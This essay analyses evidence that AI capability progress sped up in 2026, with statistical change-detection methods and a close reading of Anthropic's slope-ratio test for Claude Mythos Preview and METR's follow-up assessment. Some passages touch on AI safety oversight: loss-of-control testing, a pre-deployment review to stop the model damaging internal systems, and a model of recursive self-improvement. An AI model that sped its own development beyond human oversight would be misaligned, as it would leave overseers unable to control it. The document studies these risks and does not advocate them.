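*METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that the faster pace would probably not last. Developers had been using little of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that share very quickly. A company that devotes 1% of its computing power to reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold without buying more chips, but a second tenfold increase would take up its entire supply. The essay predicted that in 2026 or 2027, time horizons would go back to doubling about every seven months.

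A slowdown of this kind would not erase the one-off gain from a temporary speed-up. If horizons doubled every three and a half months instead of every seven for two years, they would end up about ten times as long as at the old pace, equivalent to two extra years of progress at that pace.

One reader of the essay thought the slowdown had already begun, because time horizons measured at an 80% success rate seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after o3, though from a higher level. Another reader wanted to wait for more models before calling it a trend.

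### Where the measures stand in late 2026

The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026. According to Metavert, METR's estimated doubling time for models since 2023 was about 129 days in October, almost the same as in January. But METR's test had become a weak guide. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, and from May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

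*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, based on the longer tests METR introduced in November. According to the report, horizons on these tests still double roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has reached the upper end of Cotra's January forecast, which gave only a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40 hours by the end of the year.

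The new tests also included work that calls for judgement, and the models did much worse on it. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has no long record of such tests, so nobody can tell whether progress on this kind of work sped up in 2024.

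Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026 fit a straight line on the capability index, rising 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. The latest record, set by Claude Fable 5 in June, was half a point above the line. No model had beaten it by the end of August, when the line had reached 165, but there have been gaps of more than three months between records before. These figures show neither a return to the old pace nor a second speed-up, though they don't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

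A second speed-up may nevertheless have begun at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the doubled pace that METR estimated there began in October 2025. If the public measures take as long to confirm a speed-up as they did after 2024, they will not show whether a second one has begun until the first half of 2027.

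## How much can one new result tell us about the pace?

Anyone who doesn't want to wait a year or more for the public measures has to judge the pace from the first few scores after a possible change. A simple way to do this comes from forecasting the costs of ordinary technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to polyester fibre, as random walks with drift. In such a walk, the change in each period is a constant (the drift) plus an unpredictable shock. The drift is the underlying pace, and the natural estimate of it is the average change per period. The values in between cancel out of that average, so only the first and last matter:

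estimated drift = (last value − first value) / n

where n is the number of periods. If the last value is J higher than expected, the estimate rises by J/n.

Suppose the index from the invented example has risen 15 points a year for four years, and the fifth annual score is six points above that trend. The total gain is 81 points instead of 75, so the estimated pace rises from 15 to 16.2 points a year. With 16 years of history, the estimate would rise only to about 15.4. Even a shock three times the typical size, arriving in the ninth period, would move the estimate by only one standard error.

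The jump changes the forecast much more than it changes the pace. In a random walk, the next forecast starts from the latest value, so the forecast for two years later rises by the whole six points plus twice 1.2, or 8.4. A straight line fitted to the dates would predict a return to the line, as if the shock were temporary. Farmer and Lafond got more accurate forecasts on average from the random walk, especially over short periods. For technology costs, a sensible default is therefore to treat a surprise as a one-off gain and barely change the estimated pace. In an AI index, however, some of each surprise is measurement error, which won't carry over to the next model.

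Good years also tended to come in runs. The parameter value that best matched Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors implies that about 45% of one year's surprise recurs the next year, even though the underlying rate of progress stays the same. Averaging costs over each year can create such runs by itself and may explain some of this pattern. Either way, two good results in a row are weaker evidence of a rate change than two independent surprises would be.

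This method is slow to detect a change of pace because it assumes a constant drift. If the true pace doubles after five years, from 15 to 30 points a year, the estimate a year later is only 17.5. Farmer and Lafond saw clear changes of trend in some of their data, but found them too small and too rare to ruin the forecasts. An analyst who cares about such changes has to include them as a separate possibility.

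### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The old trend is 15 points a year, and individual scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. Before any surprise, an analyst assigns an 88% probability to no change, 10% to a one-off gain and 2% to a doubled rate. The analyst's estimate for the size of a one-off gain has a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 3. Three models, released 2, 8 and 14 months after the date when the pace may have doubled, then score 6, 10 and 17.5 points above the old trend, respectively.

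A doubled rate adds an extra 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, so the expected excess after two months is only 2.5 points. For a one-off gain it is 5 points, with a wider spread, because the noise and the uncertain size of the gain combine: √(2² + 3²) = 3.6. The likelihood of a score x under each explanation is the height of a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s:

likelihood = e^(−(x − m)² / 2s²) / (s√(2π))

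The analyst multiplies each likelihood by its prior probability, then divides each product by the total so that the results add up to 100%. For the first score, x is 6.

| Explanation | Prior | Mean m | Spread s | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 88% | 0 | 2 | 0.0022 | 0.00195 | 14.5% |
| One-off gain | 10% | 5 | 3.6 | 0.1065 | 0.01065 | 79.1% |
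| Doubled rate | 2% | 2.5 | 2 | 0.0431 | 0.00086 | 6.4% |

The score is about 19 times as likely if the rate of progress has doubled as if it hasn't changed. But it is two and a half times as likely under a one-off gain as under a doubled rate, and a one-off gain was already five times as probable before the result. An analyst who ignored one-off gains would put the chance of a doubled rate at 31% instead of 6%.

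Before interpreting the second score, the analyst uses the first to raise the expected size of a one-off gain from 5 to 5.7 points. If the gain was one-off, the second excess should therefore be 5.7, give or take 2.6. The actual excess is 10, exactly what we would expect if the rate had doubled, but a larger one-off gain than expected could also explain it. By the third score, the best estimate of a one-off gain is 7.5 points. The new excess is ten points higher, more than four standard deviations away, so a one-off gain is no longer a plausible explanation.

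| Months after the possible speed-up | Points above the old line | No change | One-off gain | Doubled rate | Doubled rate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any surprise | – | 88% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 6 | 14.5% | 79.1% | 6.4% | 26% |
| 8 | 10 | under 0.1% | 70.7% | 29.3% | 67% |
| 14 | 17.5 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last column shows the same calculation for an analyst who starts with a 10% probability of a doubled rate and an 80% probability of no change. After one score, the two analysts are at 6% and 26%, and the difference comes entirely from their priors. We can't tell from history which analyst is right. The rough figure of 16% per jump from past technologies lies between the two, but those jumps were far larger. After 14 months, the priors hardly matter.

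A second result can also make a doubled rate less likely. If the second model had again been six points above the old line, the first analyst's probability of a doubled rate would have fallen from 6.4% to 1.4%.

Real scores may be noisier than those in the example. Epoch's prediction band for the next record suggests a standard deviation of about 3 points. With that much noise, the first analyst's three probabilities of a doubled rate barely change, becoming 5%, 27% and 98%. But after the first score, the probability that nothing has changed is 60% instead of 14.5%. The example also makes a doubled rate easier to detect by assuming independent errors and a known starting date, and by placing the second and third scores exactly where a doubled rate would put them.

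### Why a huge first jump can be weak evidence of faster progress

A faster rate takes time to produce a lead. In the example, a doubled rate adds only 2.5 points in two months, so a ten-point lead by then is far too large for a doubled rate to explain. No single score at two months can raise the first analyst's probability above about 9%, which it reaches at an excess of nearly five points before falling for larger excesses.

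That conclusion assumes that faster progress begins without a jump, but the two can happen together, as they did with reasoning models. The last column of the next table therefore splits the 2% prior evenly between a doubled rate alone and a doubled rate that begins with a jump. That jump has the same range of possible sizes as a one-off gain.

| Points above the old line at two months | Doubled rate, if it never begins with a jump | Doubled rate, if it begins with a jump half the time |
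|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4% | 3% |
| 5 | 9% | 9% |
| 6 | 6% | 10% |
| 8 | 1% | 13% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 17% |

After a ten-point jump, the estimated probability that progress has sped up is either almost zero or 17%, depending on whether we assume that the causes of big jumps also tend to speed up later progress. The first score provides no evidence about which assumption is right. Under both, a one-off gain is the most likely explanation for a jump of six points or more.

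### Adding up small surprises

Factories have a similar problem. An inspector measures parts as they come off a machine, and wants to know soon if the machine has drifted without stopping production for every odd part. The simplest rule is the Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm when one measurement is too far from normal, often three standard deviations. It ignores everything before the latest measurement. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total of the surprises:

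new total = max(0, old total + surprise − k)

The surprise is the distance above the expected value, in standard deviations. The allowance k makes the total shrink when values stay near what is expected, but the total never falls below zero. The inspector raises an alarm when the total passes a chosen threshold. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends setting k to half the shift that the inspector wants to catch quickly.

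With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 465 measurements and takes about ten to detect a shift of one standard deviation. A three-standard-deviation Shewhart rule, which reacts to single results, gives a false alarm about once in 370 measurements and takes 44 to detect the same shift. For a shift of three standard deviations, the Shewhart rule is slightly faster, taking 2 measurements against 2.6 for CUSUM. Reacting to single results therefore works well for large, sudden shifts. A rate change looks like a small shift in its early months, so adding up the surprises, as CUSUM does, helps most then.

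In the worked example, the first two scores are 3 and 5 standard deviations above the old line. The CUSUM total rises to 2.5 and then to 7, which triggers an alarm at eight months. If each model had been just six points above the line, the total would have risen to 2.5, 5 and then 7.5, and the alarm would still have come, at 14 months. Ordinary CUSUM can detect that the old line no longer fits, but it can't distinguish a one-off gain from a change in rate.

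A test for a rate change has to detect an excess that keeps growing. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) develops a version of CUSUM for problems like this, where the expected measurement depends on how long ago the change began. If the rate in the example doubled, the expected excess would be 1.25 points after one month, 2.5 after two, and so on.

The analyst also has to keep the old trend line fixed while looking for a change. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that if the baseline is always the recent trend, a steady acceleration keeps making the baseline steeper. Progress could then become many times faster without ever departing from the trend.

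### False alarms and detection delay

Page judged his method by two averages: the time until a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the time to detect a change that was there from the start. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains that a "trigger-happy" procedure detects changes quickly but also raises false alarms sooner. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* with a simulated series whose average rises after the 500th measurement by too little to see on a chart. A CUSUM threshold of 2 detects the rise 60 measurements later. Halving the threshold would make detection faster, but it produces a false alarm at measurement 112.

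No procedure can escape this trade-off. If α is the false-alarm rate per measurement and false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable average delay is approximately

delay = |ln α| / D

where D measures how different the data look after the change. For a shift of δ standard deviations in normally distributed data, D = δ²/2. CUSUM achieves this limit when false alarms are very rare.

For a shift of one standard deviation and one false alarm per 100 measurements, the formula gives a delay of about nine measurements. Making false alarms ten times rarer raises the delay to about 14. Halving the shift, with the original false-alarm rate, raises it to 37. Reducing false alarms therefore adds fairly little delay, while small shifts take much longer to detect than large ones.

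In Epoch's breakpoint analysis, a record-setting model appeared only about once every three months, whereas a factory can measure hundreds of parts a day. At that rate, nine measurements take just over two years. A lasting speedup gets easier to detect over time because the gap above the old trend line keeps growing. On the invented index, the expected score is three standard deviations (six points) above the old line after about five months if the rate of progress doubles, and after 16 months if it rises by only 30%.

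More measurements would shorten the wait only if they add information about the pace. Running ten benchmarks on the same model reduces the error in its score, but it can't show whether the next model will improve at the old rate or a faster one.

### Choosing the breakpoint afterwards

CUSUM checks for a change as each new score arrives. Most claims that AI progress has sped up rely instead on a breakpoint that the analyst chose after seeing the whole chart. This tends to exaggerate both the size of the change and the evidence for it.

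The standard tool is the Chow test, which compares one line through all the data with separate lines before and after a given date. If nothing has changed and the analyst names the date in advance, the test wrongly reports a break 5% of the time at the usual setting. But an analyst who tries many dates and keeps the best one picks the date where chance produced the sharpest bend. With 20 independent tries, the chance of at least one false break would be 64%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Statisticians have developed tests that allow for the search by requiring a much stronger result from the best date. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) reviews these tests and applies them to American labour productivity.

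The worked example shows how much the choice of starting date can matter. The first excess of six points fits poorly with a doubling that began two months earlier, but exactly matches one that began 4.8 months earlier. An analyst who moved the starting date to match would put the probability of a doubled rate at 24% instead of 6%. The analyst would need other evidence to justify the earlier date, such as a model released in between that was already above the trend.

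Placing a breakpoint just before a jump also makes a one-off gain look like a change in slope. Suppose scores rise at a steady 15 points a year, apart from one six-point jump. An analyst draws the new line from the last score before the jump to the latest score. The ratio of the new slope to the old one is 2.6 after three months, 1.4 after a year and 1.2 after two years. This matters for interpreting the slope ratios that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview.

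Chance has a large effect on short stretches of data, even when the analyst fixes the date in advance. Three scores spread evenly over three months, each with a standard deviation of 2 points, give a slope that is uncertain by about 11 points a year. If the true slope were 15 points a year, the measured slope would be at least 30 about 9% of the time. The uncertainty falls to about 6 points a year if the same three scores cover six months, and to about 3 if they cover a full year.

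Published ranges can also be too narrow. According to *Asymptotic properties of Bayesian inference in linear regression with a structural break* (2022), analysts usually estimate the date of a break and then calculate the slopes as if that date were certain. The estimated date can be far off, especially when the break is small. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing research experiments. Its main measure, a compute multiplier, doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months afterwards. With the date fixed, the 95% range for the later doubling time is 2.3 to 4.8 months. When the researchers re-estimated the date for each resample of the data, the range widened to 1.7 to 5.0 months. Even 5.0 months is much shorter than 14, so uncertainty about the date doesn't change the main finding here.

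A useful check is to run the same test on dates when nothing special happened. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), which studied how AI innovation and the public response to it affect each other, tested every month of 2022 for a break. Four of those months had major AI milestones and eight did not. The strongest break was in February, an ordinary month. November, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, ranked 11th out of 12. Testing only the milestone months would not have shown that ordinary months could produce equally strong results.

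Another check is to remove the newest model and see whether progress still appears to have sped up. If it doesn't, the evidence still shows only a jump. When Epoch AI compared eight curves, it dropped each score in turn and counted how often a different curve came out best. It also repeated the analysis with daily values interpolated between records, because developers can make progress look faster by releasing models more often.

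### How soon could a test detect faster AI progress?

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their capability index could reveal a speed-up. They used simulated data because they could know the true pace only in a simulation. A typical simulation had 600 models released over ten years and 30 benchmarks, with each model tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The models' true capability rose steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast, or faster in some versions. The researchers calculated the index from the benchmark scores and fitted two lines to the leading models, letting the method choose the breakpoint. They counted a speed-up as detected if the ratio of the two slopes passed a set threshold.

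Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubled rate of progress within two to three months when noise was moderate and all models sped up. Detecting a quadrupled rate took surprisingly similar time. Noise had the largest effect, and detection took about four times as long with noise at four times the baseline level as with noise at half the baseline. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. In a public summary, Ho and colleagues suggest that the method could provide an early warning and give the world more time to respond.

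The method often raises false alarms. In simulations where the pace never changed, it detected a speed-up 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. This is probably partly because it searches for the best breakpoint and then estimates the slope from a short stretch of data. The paper calls the method ad hoc, suggests borrowing better ones from sequential testing, which includes CUSUM, and recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

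We can use the false-alarm rate to calculate how likely an alarm is to be real. If the method never misses a real speed-up, and the chance of one before the alarm is 2%, then 100 such situations would produce 2 true alarms and about 37 false ones, so an alarm has about a 5% chance of being real. If the chance beforehand is 10%, an alarm raises it to about 23%. These figures are close to the 6% and 26% that came from a single six-point jump in the worked example, so a breakpoint test run after two or three months provides about as much evidence of a speed-up as one surprising score.

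Detection may also be harder on real data than in the simulations. The simulations' example noise level corresponds to between one and one and a half points on today's public index, while Epoch's band for new records implies about three. When the researchers ran the method on real scores in late 2025, it put the slope ratio for the 2024 speed-up at 1.95, below the threshold of 2. The speed-up therefore did not count as a detection even after more than a year and a half, although the method detects a simulated doubling within three months.

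## What happened when Claude Mythos Preview came in above the trend?

Anthropic began using a similar two-line test on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, introduced the slope ratio as a way to watch for faster progress. Mythos Preview was the first model the company tested this way, and it came out well above the trend.

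Anthropic calculated the ratio from the AECI, its internal capability index. It placed about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, on a single scale. It then kept only the Anthropic models that had set a new company record and fitted two straight lines to their scores. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, without searching for the best one, and got slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The table gives the slopes for the lowest and highest ratios, in AECI points a year.

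| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio | Time from breakpoint to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 4.4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 | 2 months |

### Why the shortest gap gave the largest ratio

The two estimates of the old slope are almost the same, so the difference comes from the later slope. When the breakpoint is at Opus 4.6, only one new score lies beyond it, and that score came 61 days later. In that case, the calculation is roughly

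slope ratio = points gained / (old slope × years elapsed)

so a short gap between two models makes any jump look like very fast progress.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days after the announcement, allows a rough check. It puts the old slope at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old line. That line rises 2.3 points in the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If Opus 4.6 was on the line, Mythos Preview scored 8.1 points higher than Opus 4.6, and the slope ratio is about 3.5. The ratio would have been 2.4 if Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, and 7 if it had done so a month earlier.

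An error in Mythos Preview's score also changes the ratio more over a shorter period. Each extra point adds about 0.4 to the ratio over two months, but only 0.2 over 4.4 months.

The 5.8-point jump equals about five months of progress at the old pace and is almost the same size as the six-point jump in the invented example. In that example, one such score two months after a possible change of pace raised the probability of a doubled rate to 6% or 26%, depending on the analyst's prior. The ratio of 4.3 comes from the same single score as the 5.8-point jump, so it isn't much stronger evidence.

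### How certain was the score?

Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the model solved all 35 that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts.

Even scores just short of perfect are hard to interpret. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, going from 50% to 52% corresponds to a gain of about 0.4 points on Epoch's index, while going from 95% to 97% corresponds to about 2.6 points. A small grading error near the top of the scale can therefore greatly change the estimated capability.

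Anthropic calculated error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks. It described the error bars for Mythos Preview as quite large, but they may still understate the uncertainty. Any two samples share most of their benchmarks, so their results tend to be similar. For a simple average, this method gives a spread only half as wide as the ordinary standard error.

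The error bars also don't account for any bias towards the model in Anthropic's choice of benchmarks, which the company considered its greatest source of uncertainty. The model's gains over Opus 4.6 were uneven. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, the score rose from 67% to 83%. On two long virology tasks, it rose only from 79% to 81% and from 91% to 94%. An index with more cybersecurity tests would therefore have shown a bigger jump. Anthropic used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, and acknowledged that this was itself a selection.

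Results can also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools, known as a scaffold. In one test, models had to make a piece of code run faster. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 sped it up 190-fold and Mythos Preview 399-fold. But Opus 4.6 had reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold.

Anthropic also removed groups of benchmarks or models to check whether the result depended on them. The upward bend remained, but its size varied significantly.

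Anthropic also ran a walk-forward analysis to check whether new models often look exceptional when they come out. It went back to each earlier release date and refitted the whole index with only the data available at the time. Mythos Preview's apparent break from the trend would mean little if most earlier models had also looked like the start of a faster trend, and more if none had. The system card describes this check but doesn't report how many earlier models looked like breaks, so readers can't judge from it how often the test raises false alarms.

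Anthropic concluded that its progress had sped up in the period before Mythos Preview, and attributed this to human research. But it added, "we do not know if this trend will continue with future models".

### What Anthropic and governments did in April

Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to partner organizations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing, and did not make the model generally available. The partners could use it only for cybersecurity, and were supposed to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic monitored for misuse, such as attempts to build computer worms. It did not automatically block suspicious requests, because defenders need to do much of the same work as attackers.

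The company was responding mainly to what the model could do. Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them. In an earlier project with Mozilla, Opus 4.6 exploited flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably in a later test based on those flaws, though the test left out some of the browser's usual defences. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours.

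These abilities would have required the same precautions if Mythos Preview had been on the trend line. If its lead had come entirely from mathematics, Anthropic would have had no reason to limit access to organizations that secure software. The jump may still have made the problem more urgent, since defenders had less time to prepare than the old trend suggested.

Anthropic took another precaution before it had measured the jump. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time the company reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before allowing widespread internal use, which began on 24 February. The review was meant to ensure that the model would not damage the company's own systems, so this too was a response to the expected level of capability.

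The response to the pace of progress was much more limited. Anthropic said it would keep monitoring the trend. It also judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Project Glasswing did not depend on whether the slope ratio was 1.86 or 4.3.

Government bodies were among the outside groups that tested the model before its release. The outside tests covered cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They, too, concerned the model's capabilities, not the pace of progress.

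Anthropic relaxed its restrictions without settling whether progress had sped up. In June it released its next model of this class in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners.

### How outsiders interpreted the jump

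That spring, an outside essayist calculated what would happen if the jump were the start of a faster trend. The essayist applied a speed-up of about three times, near the middle of Anthropic's range, to METR's time horizons, so that they would double every month instead of every three months. If Mythos Preview's time horizon was 87 hours, as estimated, AI would be able by the end of 2026 to complete tasks that take people more than five years.

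The essayist did not consider this likely, and thought the model was probably an outlier.

The technologist Ramez Naam had Claude Opus convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale, where the jump looked less impressive. The conversion may contain errors, since its score for the 2024 model Claude 3 Opus did not match the published one. Even a correct conversion would not rule out a large jump above Anthropic's own trend, because a model could be well above that trend while only slightly ahead of the best models from other companies.

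In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence on the model's hacking abilities. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical improvement in finding flaws was less clear. The lead in exploitation was somewhat larger than the five-month lead on Anthropic's general index.

### Why Opus 4.7 settled little

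Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after it announced Mythos Preview, and acknowledged that the new model was less capable than Mythos Preview (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). Opus 4.7 scored one point above the old trend line on the AECI, which is within the normal error. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this score as evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a larger model.

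The result looks like a return to trend, but how much it counts against faster progress depends on when the speedup would have begun. If the pace had doubled when Opus 4.6 came out in February, a model released in mid-April would score, on average, 2.6 points above the old trend line. With the 2-point error assumed in the earlier example, a score one point above that line is only 1.2 times as likely under the old pace as under the doubled one, which is almost no evidence either way.

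If the pace had doubled in late November, the change would have had more time to take effect, and the expected lead would be 5.3 points. The actual score would be about nine times as likely under the old pace as under the doubled pace. With a 3-point error, it would be less than three times as likely. Opus 4.7's score is therefore some evidence against a speed-up that began in autumn 2025 and affected all of Anthropic's models.

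However, Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's best model, so the rate of progress at the frontier could have doubled while Opus models kept improving at their old rate. Opus 4.7 also came out too soon to show whether researchers could use Mythos Preview to build better models faster, since Anthropic must already have done most of the work on it.

Anthropic's slope-ratio test includes only models that set a record, so it excluded the new score. Anthropic (2026) reported on 28 May that Claude Opus 4.8 did not set a record either. The test received no new data for two months, until Mythos 5 set a record in June.

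### METR's measurement in November

By autumn there were enough new models for a better estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October. They examined the company's benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews. METR published its assessment on 5 November.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace had doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3.

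Some observers had expected a much smaller change. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The later trend on METR's chart rises by about 29 points a year, close to the 28.8 that Anthropic estimated in April with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5. This agreement is partly luck, since Anthropic's slope used only two new scores. But that estimate, which covered 4.4 months, was much closer to METR's than the two-month estimate of 67.4 points a year. From April to October, scores would have risen by about 34 points at the two-month rate and about 14 at METR's.

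METR's result depends considerably on the method. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts for chance within the main analysis, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its analytical choices. At 1.1, an old slope of 15 points a year would become 16.5, which would hardly affect plans.

The measured acceleration also depends on the comparison period, which Bot Mutiny describes as March 2024 to October 2025 and Cotra describes as the twelve months before October 2025. If progress in that period was unusually slow, a return to normal would look like a speed-up. METR listed this as one reason the true acceleration might be smaller. It also noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were becoming saturated, the same problem that had made Mythos Preview's score uncertain in April.

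News reports sometimes made the finding sound broader than it was. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had measured progress on well-specified tasks and was uncertain how that progress related to wider real-world ability.

### Was it a one-time jump?

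The released models alone could still fit a one-off gain, in which Anthropic's scores stepped up with Mythos Preview and then continued rising at the old rate. Mowshowitz was sceptical of that explanation but considered it a valid reading of the public data. Newer unreleased models made it much less plausible because they were further above the old trend line than Mythos Preview, while a one-off gain would have left them about as far above it. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

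The unreleased models may not all be independent evidence. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of them had the same dates as released models, and inferred that each pair were versions of the same underlying model. The scores within each pair differed by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate.

Mythos Preview could also have brought both a jump and a faster pace. METR argued against a jump alone, but dprkay redrew its chart with a step up at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, and found that this fit the data quite well. The old slope was just over 15 points a year, so in dprkay's version scores would rise by about 25 points over the next year, compared with 29 on METR's main estimate. If dprkay's version is correct, a single straight line through the whole period would overstate the continuing pace, because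 its slope includes the step.

A test of Anthropic's progress also has to date released and unreleased models in the same way. If the trend rises 15 points a year, dating a model three months earlier puts it nearly four points further above the old line. If analysts dated old models by public release and new ones by first internal use, part of the apparent speed-up would come from the change in dating method.

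### What METR could not publish

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could describe the redacted material only in general terms, as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

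METR was free to publish its main conclusions, so the hidden evidence probably didn't clearly contradict them. But METR also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to read it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its data.

METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Its access this time was extensive, but Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

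### One company or the whole field?

The estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including the other developers' scores could hide some of the real acceleration.

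A company can also speed up by catching up with its competitors. Suppose the industry's best scores rise by 15 points a year, and a company that has kept the same pace is ten points behind. If it catches up within a year, its scores rise by 25 points, a slope ratio of 1.7, even though the industry's best scores have not sped up. Epoch's public index fits this possibility. At the start of September, its record score was still following the straight line that began in 2024, although the index did not include unreleased models.

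nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), went further after METR's report, looking at the public scores of each company separately. The speed-up of 2024 was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no such change that year. Anthropic's own pace roughly doubled in late 2025, which allowed it to catch up and take the lead. Each company had therefore sped up once, at a different time, and the frontier was not moving at four times its original pace.

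The public scores for each company are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist acknowledges. But they raise the possibility that Anthropic was getting the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI had gotten a year earlier. If so, the faster pace could last for some time without being the start of a feedback loop.

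## Does it matter what caused the jump?

If Anthropic's faster pace came mostly from adopting large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI, it should fade once the easy gains run out, but it could keep rising if a feedback loop caused it. The table shows how the pace on the invented index would differ by cause after the first year. The old pace was 15 points a year, and the new pace starts at 30.

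| Cause of the faster pace | Points gained after 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gain that runs out after a year, such as a one-time shift of computing power to a new training method | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| A lasting cause, such as permanently faster growth in computing power | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| A feedback loop in which each 30 points take three-quarters as long as the last 30 | 30 | 73 | 145 |

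### How a feedback loop could work

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) considers what would happen if AI took over all research on AI software while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Software here means everything except the hardware, including algorithms, training methods and data. The paper weighs a feedback loop against diminishing returns. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each further improvement is harder to find.

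In one toy model, a single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months, which is impossible, so some physical limit would have to end the acceleration.

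The outcome depends on a number called r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are working on it. Therefore

time for the next doubling / time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, and if r is 3, each takes 37% less time than the last.

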